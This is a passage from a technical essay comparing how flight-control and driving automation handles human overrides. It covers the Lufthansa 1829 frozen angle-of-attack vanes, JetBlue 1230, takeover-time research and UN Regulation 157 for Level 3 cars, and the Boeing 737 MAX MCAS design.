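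The ATSB accepted that the aircraft was unlikely to crash from this fault. Near the ground, the anti-stall protection acted only after two seconds of high readings, and the computers would have rejected the faulty unit after one second. The function that counters pitching up worked only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear retracted. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the pilots did nothing. These limits on when and how far the protections could act reduced the danger of false data, although they did not help the people in the cabin.

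Airbus first gave crews a procedure for the fault and then redesigned the algorithm. The ATSB judged that the same type of accident would not happen again. It listed several measures that would have stopped or weakened the fault, such as checking whether each reading was plausible given the aircraft's pitch. The maker of the air data unit agreed to improve its self-tests. The unit had probably produced the spikes by attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another, but nobody established what triggered this. The ATSB considered whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip, but did not have enough evidence to decide.

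### Lufthansa 1829: a correct sensor in the minority

On the Lufthansa flight, the false readings lasted an hour and a half rather than a fraction of a second. According to BFU (2015), Germany's air accident investigation bureau, an A321 with 109 people on board left Bilbao for Munich on the morning of 5 November 2014. About eight minutes after take-off, two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze at roughly 4.5 degrees, while the third kept working.

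An angle of 4.5 degrees is harmless at low speed, and the aircraft climbed normally for several more minutes. As an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, its wing stalls at a smaller angle, so the computers reduce both Alpha Prot, the angle at which the protection starts to act, and Alpha Max, the higher angle that is the most a pilot can demand. As the A321 accelerated, Alpha Prot fell below the frozen reading.

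The co-pilot saw on the speed display that something was wrong and disconnected the autopilot. This was a reasonable override, but it triggered the protection by lowering its threshold from one degree above Alpha Prot to Alpha Prot itself, which was then 4.2 degrees. The nose dropped, and within a minute the aircraft was descending at about 4,000 feet per minute.

### Why pulling back only limited the descent

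Once the protection is active, the stick commands an angle of attack instead of the usual change of pitch. A released stick commands Alpha Prot, and a stick pulled fully back commands Alpha Max. If the measured angle is greater than the commanded angle, the computers lower the nose until the two match. On Lufthansa 1829 the measured angle was frozen, so lowering the nose could not make them match, and the computers would keep lowering it for as long as the pilot commanded less than 4.5 degrees.

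The table gives a rough estimate of the pull needed to cancel the nose-down command. The limits were 4.2 and 5.8 degrees when the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot. The estimate assumes that the demanded angle rises in proportion to the pull, and that both limits fall by the same amount as the aircraft speeds up.

| Fall in both limits | Alpha Prot | Alpha Max | Pull needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2° | 5.8° | 19% |
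| 0.5° | 3.7° | 5.3° | 50% |
| 0.8° | 3.4° | 5.0° | 69% |
| 1.3° | 2.9° | 4.5° | 100% |
| 1.5° | 2.7° | 4.3° | Even a full pull is not enough |

Diving made the problem worse, because the aircraft gained speed and the limits fell further. The co-pilot had pulled the stick as far as three quarters of the way back without stopping the descent. About 45 seconds after the autopilot went off, the captain took over and pulled the stick fully back. The nose rose, and the aircraft levelled out at about 27,000 feet, having lost some 4,000 feet. The captain had to hold the stick about two thirds of the way back to stay at that height. On the assumptions in the table, if the limits had been another half a degree lower, staying there would have required a full pull.

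The computers compared the three vanes. The two frozen readings agreed, so about a minute after the autopilot went off, the computers rejected the third air data unit, the only one with a correct angle. The A340 test flight in 1991 had already shown that two wrong vanes could cause the computers to reject a correct one. Using the middle value would have filtered out the spikes on Qantas 72 but would not have helped here.

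### Fifty-five minutes to find the switch

The crew had stopped the descent in about a minute and a half, but they could not use the autopilot, and one of them had to keep pulling back on the sidestick. They confirmed that the airspeed was correct and looked in the quick reference handbook, which had no procedure for their situation. They then reset two flight computers one after the other, without effect.

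| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:03:52 | The co-pilot disconnects the autopilot |
| 08:05:20 | The aircraft is flying level again |
| 08:11 | An automatic message sends all three angle-of-attack values to technicians on the ground |
| 08:24 | The crew ask the technicians for help |
| 08:31 | They report that they have to pull constantly |
| 08:36 | They switch off air data unit 3; nothing improves, so they switch it back on |
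| 08:52 | The technicians suggest that vanes 1 and 2 may have frozen |
| 08:57 | They add that switching off unit 2 may be enough |
| 08:59 | The crew switch off unit 2, and the aircraft changes to alternate law |

The crew first switched off unit 3, which had the correct reading. The technicians had suggested looking up the angle-of-attack values and switching off that unit if necessary, perhaps because a fault message named its vane. Switching off unit 2 then worked because the computers had already rejected unit 3, so only one usable source remained, too few for the anti-stall protection to operate. The captain could stop pulling back on the sidestick, and the autopilot worked again. The crew used the last hour of the flight to prepare for the landing.

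Diagnosis took up most of the delay, and pressing the button took almost no time. The data that identified the fault reached the ground within eight minutes, but another 41 minutes passed before the technicians wrote that two vanes might have frozen.

If the captain's full pull had failed, the crew would have had less than eight minutes rather than 55, assuming the aircraft fell from 31,000 feet to sea level at a steady 4,000 feet per minute. They would probably have had even less time, because the dive would have steepened if nobody could stop it.

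### The emergency directive, and an earlier one

On 8 December 2014, Airbus told A320-family operators to switch off two of the three air data units if this happened again. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the procedure compulsory the next day. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015) repeats that order and warns that, in the worst case, even pulling the sidestick fully back might not stop the nose from dropping. It also requires airlines to replace certain makes of vane, within seven months on the A318 and A321 and 22 months on the A319 and A320. US regulators followed with a similar rule, according to the US Department of Transportation.

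Regulators had known about the danger for two years. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2012-0264-E* (2012) describes an A330 whose vanes all became blocked during a climb, and warns that pilots of A320-family aircraft might be unable to counter the resulting nose-down command. It added an emergency procedure to the manuals of aircraft with a particular cone-shaped plate around the vanes, because investigators suspected the plate had contributed to the blockage.

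EASA also told airlines to remove the procedure once they had replaced the plate, and a later directive gave them until July 2013 to do so. This may explain why the Lufthansa crew found nothing in their handbook, although BFU does not discuss it. Removing the procedure after replacing the plates made sense only if nothing else could block two vanes. When BFU and the manufacturer examined Lufthansa's vanes, they found no dirt, damage or defect that explained the blockage.

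The 2012 and 2014 events also cast doubt on Airbus's earlier calculation for the A330 that it was almost impossible for two sources to give false data at once. That estimate used failure data from the makers of the air data units. Two vanes on the same aircraft fly through the same rain and cold, so they can fail together far more often than two unrelated electronic faults would coincide.

### JetBlue 1230: corrected before a person could act

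JetBlue 1230 was flying from Cancún to Newark on 30 October 2025 when its A320 pitched down at 35,000 feet in clear, smooth air. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its preliminary findings in January 2026, reproduced as *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

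BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigators, reports that the descent lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The pilots did not need to override anything, and could hardly have done so in time to protect the people in the cabin. Under the invented response times used earlier, only about 1% of people would respond within one second.

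In November 2025, the NTSB thought the pitch-down had probably occurred during a switch between the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers, or ELACs. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) explains that if one of the flight control computers fails, the others automatically take over. The airline's fault report, however, listed ELAC 2 as the cause.

In an account issued three weeks later and quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, Airbus identified a vulnerability to solar flares in one type of ELAC running software version L104. Radiation from the sun can change data stored in a chip, and Airbus warned that this could move the elevator violently enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

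Both accounts could be true, because radiation might have corrupted data in ELAC 2 and the aircraft might have pitched down before or while the other computer took over. The software seems to have mattered, whatever the trigger, because airlines could solve the problem by fitting ELACs with another software version, L103+. The NTSB's preliminary text is more cautious than Airbus's. It lists the ELAC software only as a possible contributing factor and does not mention solar radiation. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database of US investigations, still listed the inquiry as ongoing in August 2026.

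Nothing published so far shows that the anti-stall protection was active on JetBlue 1230 or that the angle-of-attack data were wrong. The event belongs with the other two mainly because a flight computer with full control of the elevators moved them without good reason.

Airbus and the regulators acted before anyone had settled the cause. On 28 November 2025, EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place that could do the work. AirlineGeeks' *Airlines Begin Fleet Fixes After FAA A320 Directive* (2025) reported about 545 affected aircraft on the US register. Worldwide, about 6,000 were potentially affected, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*, and Airbus soon reported that fewer than 100 still needed the work.

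### Would softer protections have helped?

| | Qantas 72 (first pitch-down) | Lufthansa 1829 | JetBlue 1230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time without effective control, or length of the event | 1.8 s | 55 min until the crew removed the protection | 4–5 s |
| Height lost | 690 ft | About 4,000 ft | About 100 ft |
| What ended it | The false value faded | The pilots pulled back, then switched off unit 2 | The autopilot corrected it |
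| People injured | 119 (both pitch-downs) | None | 22 |

Lufthansa 1829 was the most dangerous of the three events, although nobody was injured. The nose dropped by about eight degrees over many seconds, gently enough for people to stay in their seats, but the nose-down command would have continued until the aircraft reached the ground. On Qantas 72 and JetBlue 1230, the sudden movement injured people almost at once, but the aircraft was soon back under control.

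A soft protection, which yields to a firm pull, would probably have stopped the Lufthansa descent well before the captain had to take over, because the co-pilot pulled back promptly. On Qantas 72 it would have given the captain about two more seconds of control and perhaps softened the movement. It could not have prevented most of the injuries, because even the captain's immediate reaction came after the nose had started to drop. Better filtering of the data and fastened seat belts would have done more to prevent them. A soft protection that keeps acting can also wear a crew down, as MCAS, an automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX, later did.

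One compromise is to keep the hard limit but make the bypass easier to find, which is roughly what the 2014 directive did. Crews could then follow a written procedure instead of diagnosing the problem over text messages. The risk is that pilots will turn off a protection they need. Air France 447, an A330, crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the computers dropped to alternate law. One of the pilots held the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. In normal law, with correct angle-of-attack data, the protection would have been available to prevent that stall.

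## Automated cars that hand control back to the driver

A car with conditional automation, Level 3 on the car industry's six-level scale, does all the driving in certain conditions, such as on a motorway in good weather. The driver has to be ready to take over when the car reaches its limits but may be watching a film until then, whereas an airline crew has to monitor the instruments even when the autopilot is flying. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver remains fully responsible and has to keep watching the road.

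When a Level 3 car cannot keep driving itself, it issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver must start driving. The time budget runs from that request to the point the automation cannot handle, such as a crash scene blocking the lane. The takeover time is how long the driver takes after the request to first move the controls deliberately. The time budget resembles the time available in the earlier timing formula, but it excludes any time the software used before the request.

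### From the request to safe control

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway when it detects a crash 194 metres ahead, seven seconds away. The driver is reading messages on a phone. When the car beeps, the driver has to recognise the sound, put the phone down, look up, take hold of the wheel and move a foot near the pedals. The driver then has to find the obstacle, check whether the next lane is free, and choose between braking and changing lanes. The takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate input. The car still has to slow down or change lanes after that, and the driver has to steady it.

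Experimenters who time how long drivers take to resume control stop timing at different points, some as soon as the driver's hands touch the wheel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review, instead uses the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually detect when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. Its reason is that people take about as long to get their hands and feet into position in an easy situation as in a hard one, probably because the movement is largely a reflex, while the time they need to understand the road varies much more. The measure is imperfect because a startled driver can jerk the wheel by more than 2 degrees before understanding the situation.

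### How long drivers take

The review covers 100 articles from 2010 to 2025, six of them earlier reviews. It draws on two large collections of takeover times, with rather different results. Favarò and colleagues gathered 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers. The mean takeover time ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds depending on the manufacturer, with an average of 1.14 seconds. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies, many of them in simulators, and found mean times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds.

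Part of the gap may come from the difference between real cars and simulators, as Liang and colleagues suggest. The manufacturers' drivers were probably also trained testers who were already watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over. In both simulators and real cars, a minority of drivers take far longer than the average.

The review lists 23 factors that affect takeover time, including drowsiness, fatigue, trust in the automation and the difficulty of the traffic. Körber and colleagues measured two of them together in 2016. These are the mean times, in seconds, for their younger drivers:

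| Traffic | No other task | Phone conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| Medium | 3.32 | 3.70 |
| Heavy | 3.52 | 3.66 |

Heavy traffic added about a second, and the phone conversation added less than half a second. Older drivers in the same experiment were about as fast as younger ones. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, however, older drivers who had been reading took 0.7 seconds longer than younger ones, so the effect of age is unsettled.

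The form of the request also affects response time slightly. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues, people watching a video took an average of 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual signal alone and 1.88 seconds to a visual signal with vibration.

Drivers also take longer when they have more time. Wu and colleagues tried four time budgets:

| Time budget | Mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s |
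| 7 s | 2.98 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s |

This complicates the timing formula, which treats the response time as independent of the time available. A designer cannot assume that drivers will respond as quickly under a long time budget as they did in tests with a short one. Still, the mean response was only 1.4 seconds longer with the 11-second budget than with the 3-second one, so most of the extra eight seconds remained for the manoeuvre itself.

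### Whether seven seconds is enough

Many experiments give drivers a time budget of seven seconds to take back control, following a 2013 study by Gold and colleagues. Researchers recommend budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues subtracted the typical takeover time from the recommended budget in ten studies and called the remainder the takeover buffer. The average driver took 2.65 seconds to respond, which left a buffer of 6.00 seconds.

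These recommendations are limited evidence of how much time drivers need. Of the 11 studies in the review's comparison, eight recommended a time budget at least as long as the longest they had tested, and two of those eight had tested only one. A study that tests four and seven seconds can show that four is worse, but not whether seven is enough.

For *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), Liang, Calvert and van Lint put 57 people aged 18 to 72 in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. The simulated car drove itself along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h. After 30 to 60 seconds, it beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" because a crash was blocking the lane seven seconds ahead. The driver had to pull out, pass the crash and return to the right-hand lane.

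Each participant did this nine times, with three levels of traffic (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) and three versions of a memory task. In the task, a blue box moved around a screen, and the participant pressed a button when its position matched the one a set number of steps earlier, which is much harder with two steps than with one.

The researchers recorded how close the car came to a collision, measured in seconds, and how sharply the driver braked and steered. After each run, participants rated how satisfied they were with their performance and how worried they were about an accident. They also used a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked.

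Denser traffic made all six measures worse. A harder memory task brought the cars closer to a collision, lowered satisfaction and increased worry, but had no clear effect on braking, steering or the wish for more time. Liang and colleagues concluded that a uniform seven seconds often fails to meet drivers' needs in complex conditions. The result was harsher manoeuvres and less comfort, but no takeover ended in a crash.

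Drivers who needed longer to respond also wanted a longer budget. The researchers fitted a line to the preferences:

preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

A driver who responds in 2 seconds would prefer to have about 7.9 seconds to take over, and one who responds in 5 seconds would prefer about 10.4.

Drivers performed best when they had five to six seconds left after taking over. But the researchers did not vary this remaining time directly. The time budget was always seven seconds, so a driver had six seconds left only by responding within one. The fast responders may have done better because they were more skilled or alert, or because traffic was lighter, rather than because they had more time left. The experiment also could not show whether eight or ten seconds would have been better still.

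If a driver needs about five seconds after taking over, a seven-second budget is tight. The next table is based on the means and spreads that Körber and colleagues measured, with a lognormal distribution as in the earlier invented example.

| Situation | In control within 7 s | 5 s left from a 7 s budget | 5 s left from a 10 s budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic, no other task | 99.8% | 30% | 98% |
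| Heavy traffic, phone conversation | 98% | 5% | 87% |

Nearly everyone takes over in time, but on a busy road almost nobody does so with five seconds left. The last column is somewhat optimistic, because people would probably respond more slowly if they had ten seconds to take over.

Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive time budget instead. The car would predict the driver's takeover time from the traffic and from sensors in the cabin, then add 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds otherwise. The average gap between this budget and the one participants preferred was 13% smaller than with a fixed budget of seven seconds.

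That gain is modest and may not come from adaptation. The rule gives more than seven seconds to anyone who takes longer than 0.65 seconds to respond, and the participants mostly wanted more than seven. A fixed budget of nine seconds might have done as well. The rule also has an odd jump, so a driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.9 seconds gets 9.25 seconds, while a slower driver at 3.1 seconds gets only 8.4. Nobody has yet driven with these adaptive budgets, so their effect on safety is unknown.

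### Why a longer budget is not always better

A very early request to take over can seem like a false alarm because the driver looks up and sees an open road, and may then go back to watching a film. Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment with two-stage warnings, in which a first signal tells the driver to prepare and a second tells them to act. They found that a seven-second gap between the signals worked well, but a nine-second gap left people paying more attention to their other task.

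The car also has to identify the problem early enough. To give the driver 15 seconds at 130 km/h, it must issue the request 540 metres in advance. That is easy for a motorway exit on a map, but probably impossible for a lost load in the lane. A car that issued a request at every distant sign of trouble would interrupt its driver constantly, and drivers may stop responding if many requests are needless. The developers of the F-16's ground collision system delayed its action for a similar reason.

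Speed matters too. Tanshi and Söffker found seven seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80.

Liang and colleagues' review describes the relationship as an upside-down U, in which results improve as the time budget grows and then decline. The improvement is well supported, but the decline is mostly a hypothesis. The studies suggest that safety levels off and that comfort and efficiency decline slowly. Some evidence suggests otherwise; for example, elderly drivers told Yin and Pan that they preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues call for experiments to measure the curve. The evidence so far supports a budget of about ten seconds because more time brings little benefit, but it does not show that more time causes crashes.

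### Tempe, 2018: the software used up the operator's time

A driver can't benefit from a generous time budget if the request to take over comes late. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's final report in 2019 used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

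| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | It classifies her as "other" again and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | It determines that she is in the car's path and that steering around her will not work |
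| 0.2 s | The car sounds an alert and begins to slow gently |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's lane. After it detected the emergency, it waited one second before doing anything. Uber had added this pause because false alarms could make the car brake violently. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while the computer was driving.

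At the car's speed of about 44 mph, hard braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 28 metres, so a warning at the first radar detection would have given the operator roughly four seconds to start braking. The actual alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking at a phone until about one second before impact, and the NTSB gave this failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Uber was relying on the operator, whose job was mostly to watch the car drive itself, to notice the danger without a warning.

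### Ten seconds, then a stop

The main international rules for conditional automation, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), reduce this dependence on the driver. They cover automated lane keeping on roads that separate opposing traffic and ban pedestrians and cyclists. The original version, which took effect in January 2021, limited speed to 60 km/h. The amended version, which took effect in January 2023, permits up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself during an emergency stop. The UN treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation.

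The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". If the problem is foreseeable, such as the end of the motorway, the car must make the demand early enough that it could still stop on its own before that point. If the problem is unexpected, such as missing lane markings, the car must make the demand as soon as it detects the problem. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, an automatic stop meant to minimise danger to the occupants and other road users.

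| Time after the demand starts | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car gives a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and turns off films and other entertainment on its screens |
| 4 s at the latest | The warning becomes stronger and includes a vibration or similar physical signal |
| 10 s at the earliest | The car begins the minimum-risk manoeuvre |
| About 19 s | The car comes to a stop, if it was doing 130 km/h |

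The last row is based on a car that holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most it should normally use in this manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about 360 metres before it began to brake and another 160 while stopping, so it would have to make the demand at least 520 metres before a foreseeable problem. At 60 km/h, 200 metres would be enough.

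Under the ten-second rule, the car must wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over before it starts to stop. People often describe this as a deadline for the driver, but the driver can still take over during the stop. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten seconds, according to Liang and colleagues.

Ignoring a takeover request has very different consequences under Regulation 157 than it did in the simulator experiments. In Delft, a participant who ignored the request would have hit the crash scene after seven seconds. Regulation 157 requires the car to keep driving during the request, brake for obstacles, and stop if nobody takes over, so the driver's response time mainly determines whether the trip continues. Even a driver who took 19.79 seconds, the slowest average in the research, would be in a stationary car with its hazard lights flashing.

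Stopping a car on a motorway carries some risk. The regulation requires manufacturers to choose the least risky place available, which may be the hard shoulder but can also be the lane the car is already in, where traffic behind has to stop or swerve. Stopping is probably still the best default when the alternative is a moving car that nobody is driving.

When equipment fails, the car must issue a transition demand if the fault prevents it from meeting the regulation. After a severe fault, such as the loss of its power supply or an electronic control unit, it may begin to stop at once, without first giving the driver ten seconds to take over. The United Nations accepts that the car may then be unable to meet all the requirements, and asks only that it aim to hand over control safely.

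The car also has to check that the driver is able to respond. At least two signs, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, must have shown within the past 30 seconds that the driver is available. If not, the car gives a warning, then issues a transition demand no more than 15 seconds later. A driver who lost consciousness just after passing these checks could travel for 55 seconds, or about 2 kilometres at 130 km/h, before the car began to stop. This delay is much less serious than it would be in a diving F-16, because the automation would be driving throughout.

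### New rules for cars that may not need a driver

A car that can always stop safely by itself may not need a driver to take over. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

The text, provisionally numbered Regulation 185, is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object. The text becomes binding unless more than a fifth of them object.

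Regulation 157 sets fixed times and braking limits. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented argument that the car is safe, and monitoring after the car goes on sale. Such an argument can cover situations that no test anticipated, but outsiders will find it harder to check than a ten-second rule. The forum also drafted a parallel text for countries such as the United States, which use a separate agreement. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, lists safe interaction between the user and the system among the subjects it covers.

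Regulation 157 still applies to cars that hand control back to the driver. The next amendments go to a vote in March 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes them as changes to approval procedures and safety management, so they should not affect the ten-second rule.

### Which inputs override the car

A driver does not have to wait for a transition demand. Regulation 157 describes how the car must treat each kind of input.

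| Driver's action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Steering firmly enough to pass a threshold | Overrides the automatic steering and normally turns the system off |
| Braking harder than the car is braking | Overrides the speed control, and turns the system off if the driver is holding the wheel |
| Pressing the accelerator | May override the speed control, and if so turns the system off when the driver is holding the wheel |
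| Pressing either pedal past a threshold | Starts a transition demand |
| Using the turn signal | Starts a transition demand |
| Pressing the off switch | Turns the system off, with a safeguard against accidental presses |
| Taking the wheel during a demand or a minimum-risk manoeuvre | Turns the system off if the car confirms that the driver is attentive |

Most of these conditions prevent the car from being left unsteered. A driver who brakes with both hands off the wheel has overridden the speed control but has not shown they are ready to steer, so the automation stays on and issues a demand. The thresholds are meant to keep an accidental bump, such as a knee hitting the wheel, from counting as a decision to drive. The car judges attention by checking whether the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors, or has turned their head towards the driving task.

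The introduction to the regulation states that the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed rules contain exceptions. The car may reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's steering, braking or accelerating if it detects that this input is creating an imminent risk of collision. The regulation defines an imminent risk as one that the car could not avoid by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. During an emergency manoeuvre, the car may also delay switching the system off until the danger has passed.

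In the terms used earlier, the automation is a soft protection that can briefly become a hard one. Suppose a driver wakes from a doze, grabs the wheel and steers towards a lorry in the next lane. If the car followed the driver's steering, it would crash. But if the sensors had detected a lorry in a lane that was actually empty, blocking the steering could prevent a swerve that the driver needed. This is the same problem as with Airbus, except that a car's limit depends on detecting a particular collision and should last only as long as that risk does.

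### Texas, 2026: a harmful override that the car obeyed

At about 8 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The car was using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which despite its name is a Level 2 system, so the driver was responsible throughout. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), found from the car's data that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The speed limit was 30 mph, and the car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed. The street ended at a junction where the car had to turn right, but it went straight on.

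The driver told investigators that the car was in self-driving mode, which Tesla disputed, according to ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026). The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since the NTSB found that the driver had engaged the system and then overridden it. Someone who presses the accelerator while the car is steering might well believe that it is still driving itself. Texas authorities have charged the driver with manslaughter.

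Fortune (2026) reported that the finding suggests the software was not to blame. That is a reasonable reading of the pedal data, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or established why the driver pressed the pedal. A deliberate act, a medical problem and mistaking one pedal for the other would each need a different remedy.

In Katy, the driver's input overrode the automated system and the car accelerated towards a house, whereas the driver in Tempe had almost no time left to correct the system. Faster or easier overrides would not have prevented the Katy crash and could make similar crashes more likely. Regulation 157 would not have prevented it either, because it covers a different class of system and allows, but does not require, carmakers to suppress a dangerous input.

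There is a good case for requiring some form of automatic limit on acceleration when the driver seems to have pressed the accelerator by mistake. A driver rarely has a sound reason to accelerate to 70 mph towards the end of a residential street, and a car that has map data and detects a building ahead has strong evidence of an error. However, full acceleration is occasionally the right choice, for instance to clear a railway crossing as a train approaches, and a false detection could then be fatal.

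A soft limit might handle both cases. The car could cut power when it detects a collision ahead, then restore it if the driver releases the accelerator and presses it again. Someone who has confused the pedals tends to keep pressing the wrong one, so the pause would give the brakes time to work. A driver on a railway crossing would lose perhaps a second. But a panicking driver may also stamp on the pedal repeatedly, which would restore the power. Carmakers would have to test this with frightened people, which is hard to do realistically in a simulator.

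## Boeing 737 MAX: an override that had to be repeated

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor measured a high angle of attack. It was a soft protection, unlike the hard limits on an Airbus, so pilots could stop it with a switch on the control wheel. However, it could start again five seconds after they released the switch.

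False angle-of-attack readings triggered MCAS on two flights that crashed. Lion Air 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault and landed safely.

### How MCAS worked

The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at the tail of an airliner. Pilots trim, or balance, the aircraft by tilting the stabilizer. They use the control column to move the elevators, which are at the stabilizer's rear edge. When the aircraft is well trimmed, the pilot can almost let go of the column. If the stabilizer is tilted too far, the pilot has to keep pulling or pushing, and with enough tilt the elevators cannot counteract it.

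The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and at high angles of attack they and their housings tended to push the nose up. Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to counter this. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the version that Boeing first delivered. It worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted, and it followed these steps:

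1. If the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabilizer nose-down for up to about 10 seconds.
2. If the angle then fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.
3. If a pilot pressed the electric trim switch, MCAS stopped and the stabilizer followed the switch.
4. If the measured angle was still high 5 seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS tilted the stabilizer nose-down again.

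Lowering the nose reduces the angle measured by a working sensor, which ends the cycle, but a faulty sensor's reading stays high whatever the aircraft does, as it did with the frozen vanes on Lufthansa 1829.

When a pilot pressed the switch to override the function, the press also reset it. A press of any length was enough, according to the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2020). A pilot who pressed the switch for half a second would undo half a second of movement, then face up to 10 seconds more. Each activation moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount wherever it already was, so any movement the pilots did not undo added up.

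The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between them. The version of MCAS on the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker used two. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that a Boeing engineer asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

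In June 2016, a Boeing test pilot found that MCAS was working against the pilot's attempts to trim. One engineer wrote that a pilot could fight it and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not consider this a safety problem. At a review meeting, Boeing's engineers decided against a redesign to deal with false readings.

### What each override could do

| Control | What it could do | What it could not do |
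|---|---|---|
| Control column | Raise the nose at once with the elevators | Stop MCAS or move the stabilizer |
| Electric trim switches | Stop MCAS and move the stabilizer back | Keep MCAS off after the pilot released them |
| Cutout switches | Disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabilizer, which stopped MCAS | Undo earlier movements, or leave the pilots' own electric trim working |
| Hand wheel | Move the stabilizer without the motor | Move it quickly, or against a heavy load |
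| Flap lever | Keep MCAS inactive while the flaps were out | Move the stabilizer back |

Pulling back on the column was the natural reaction. On earlier 737s, pulling against automatic trim stopped it, but Boeing had to disable that feature for MCAS, which was meant to work while a pilot was pulling back.

The trim and cutout switches worked best when the crew first used electric trim to bring the stabilizer back, then used the cutout switches to cut off the motor before MCAS started again. If the crew cut off the motor first, the stabilizer would stay in the wrong position and they could move it only with the hand wheel. Under the original design, a pilot had 5 seconds after releasing the trim switch to reach the cutout switches before MCAS activated again.

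Extending the flaps would also have stopped MCAS, but pilots had no reason to try it. In March 2016, the FAA had approved Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual. Most MAX pilots first learned of MCAS from a message Boeing sent to airlines 12 days after the Lion Air crash.

### Why the hand wheel becomes too heavy

The hand wheel moves cables that turn a long screw, which raises or lowers the front edge of the stabilizer. To turn the wheel, the crew must overcome friction and the force of the air on the tail.

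After MCAS has tilted the stabilizer to lower the aircraft's nose, the stabilizer's front edge is too high. The pilots pull the column to keep the nose up, which raises the elevators at the back of the stabilizer. Air presses down on the raised elevators, behind the stabilizer's pivot, which pushes the front edge up. The crew need to turn the trim wheel to bring the front edge down, so pulling the column makes the wheel harder to turn.

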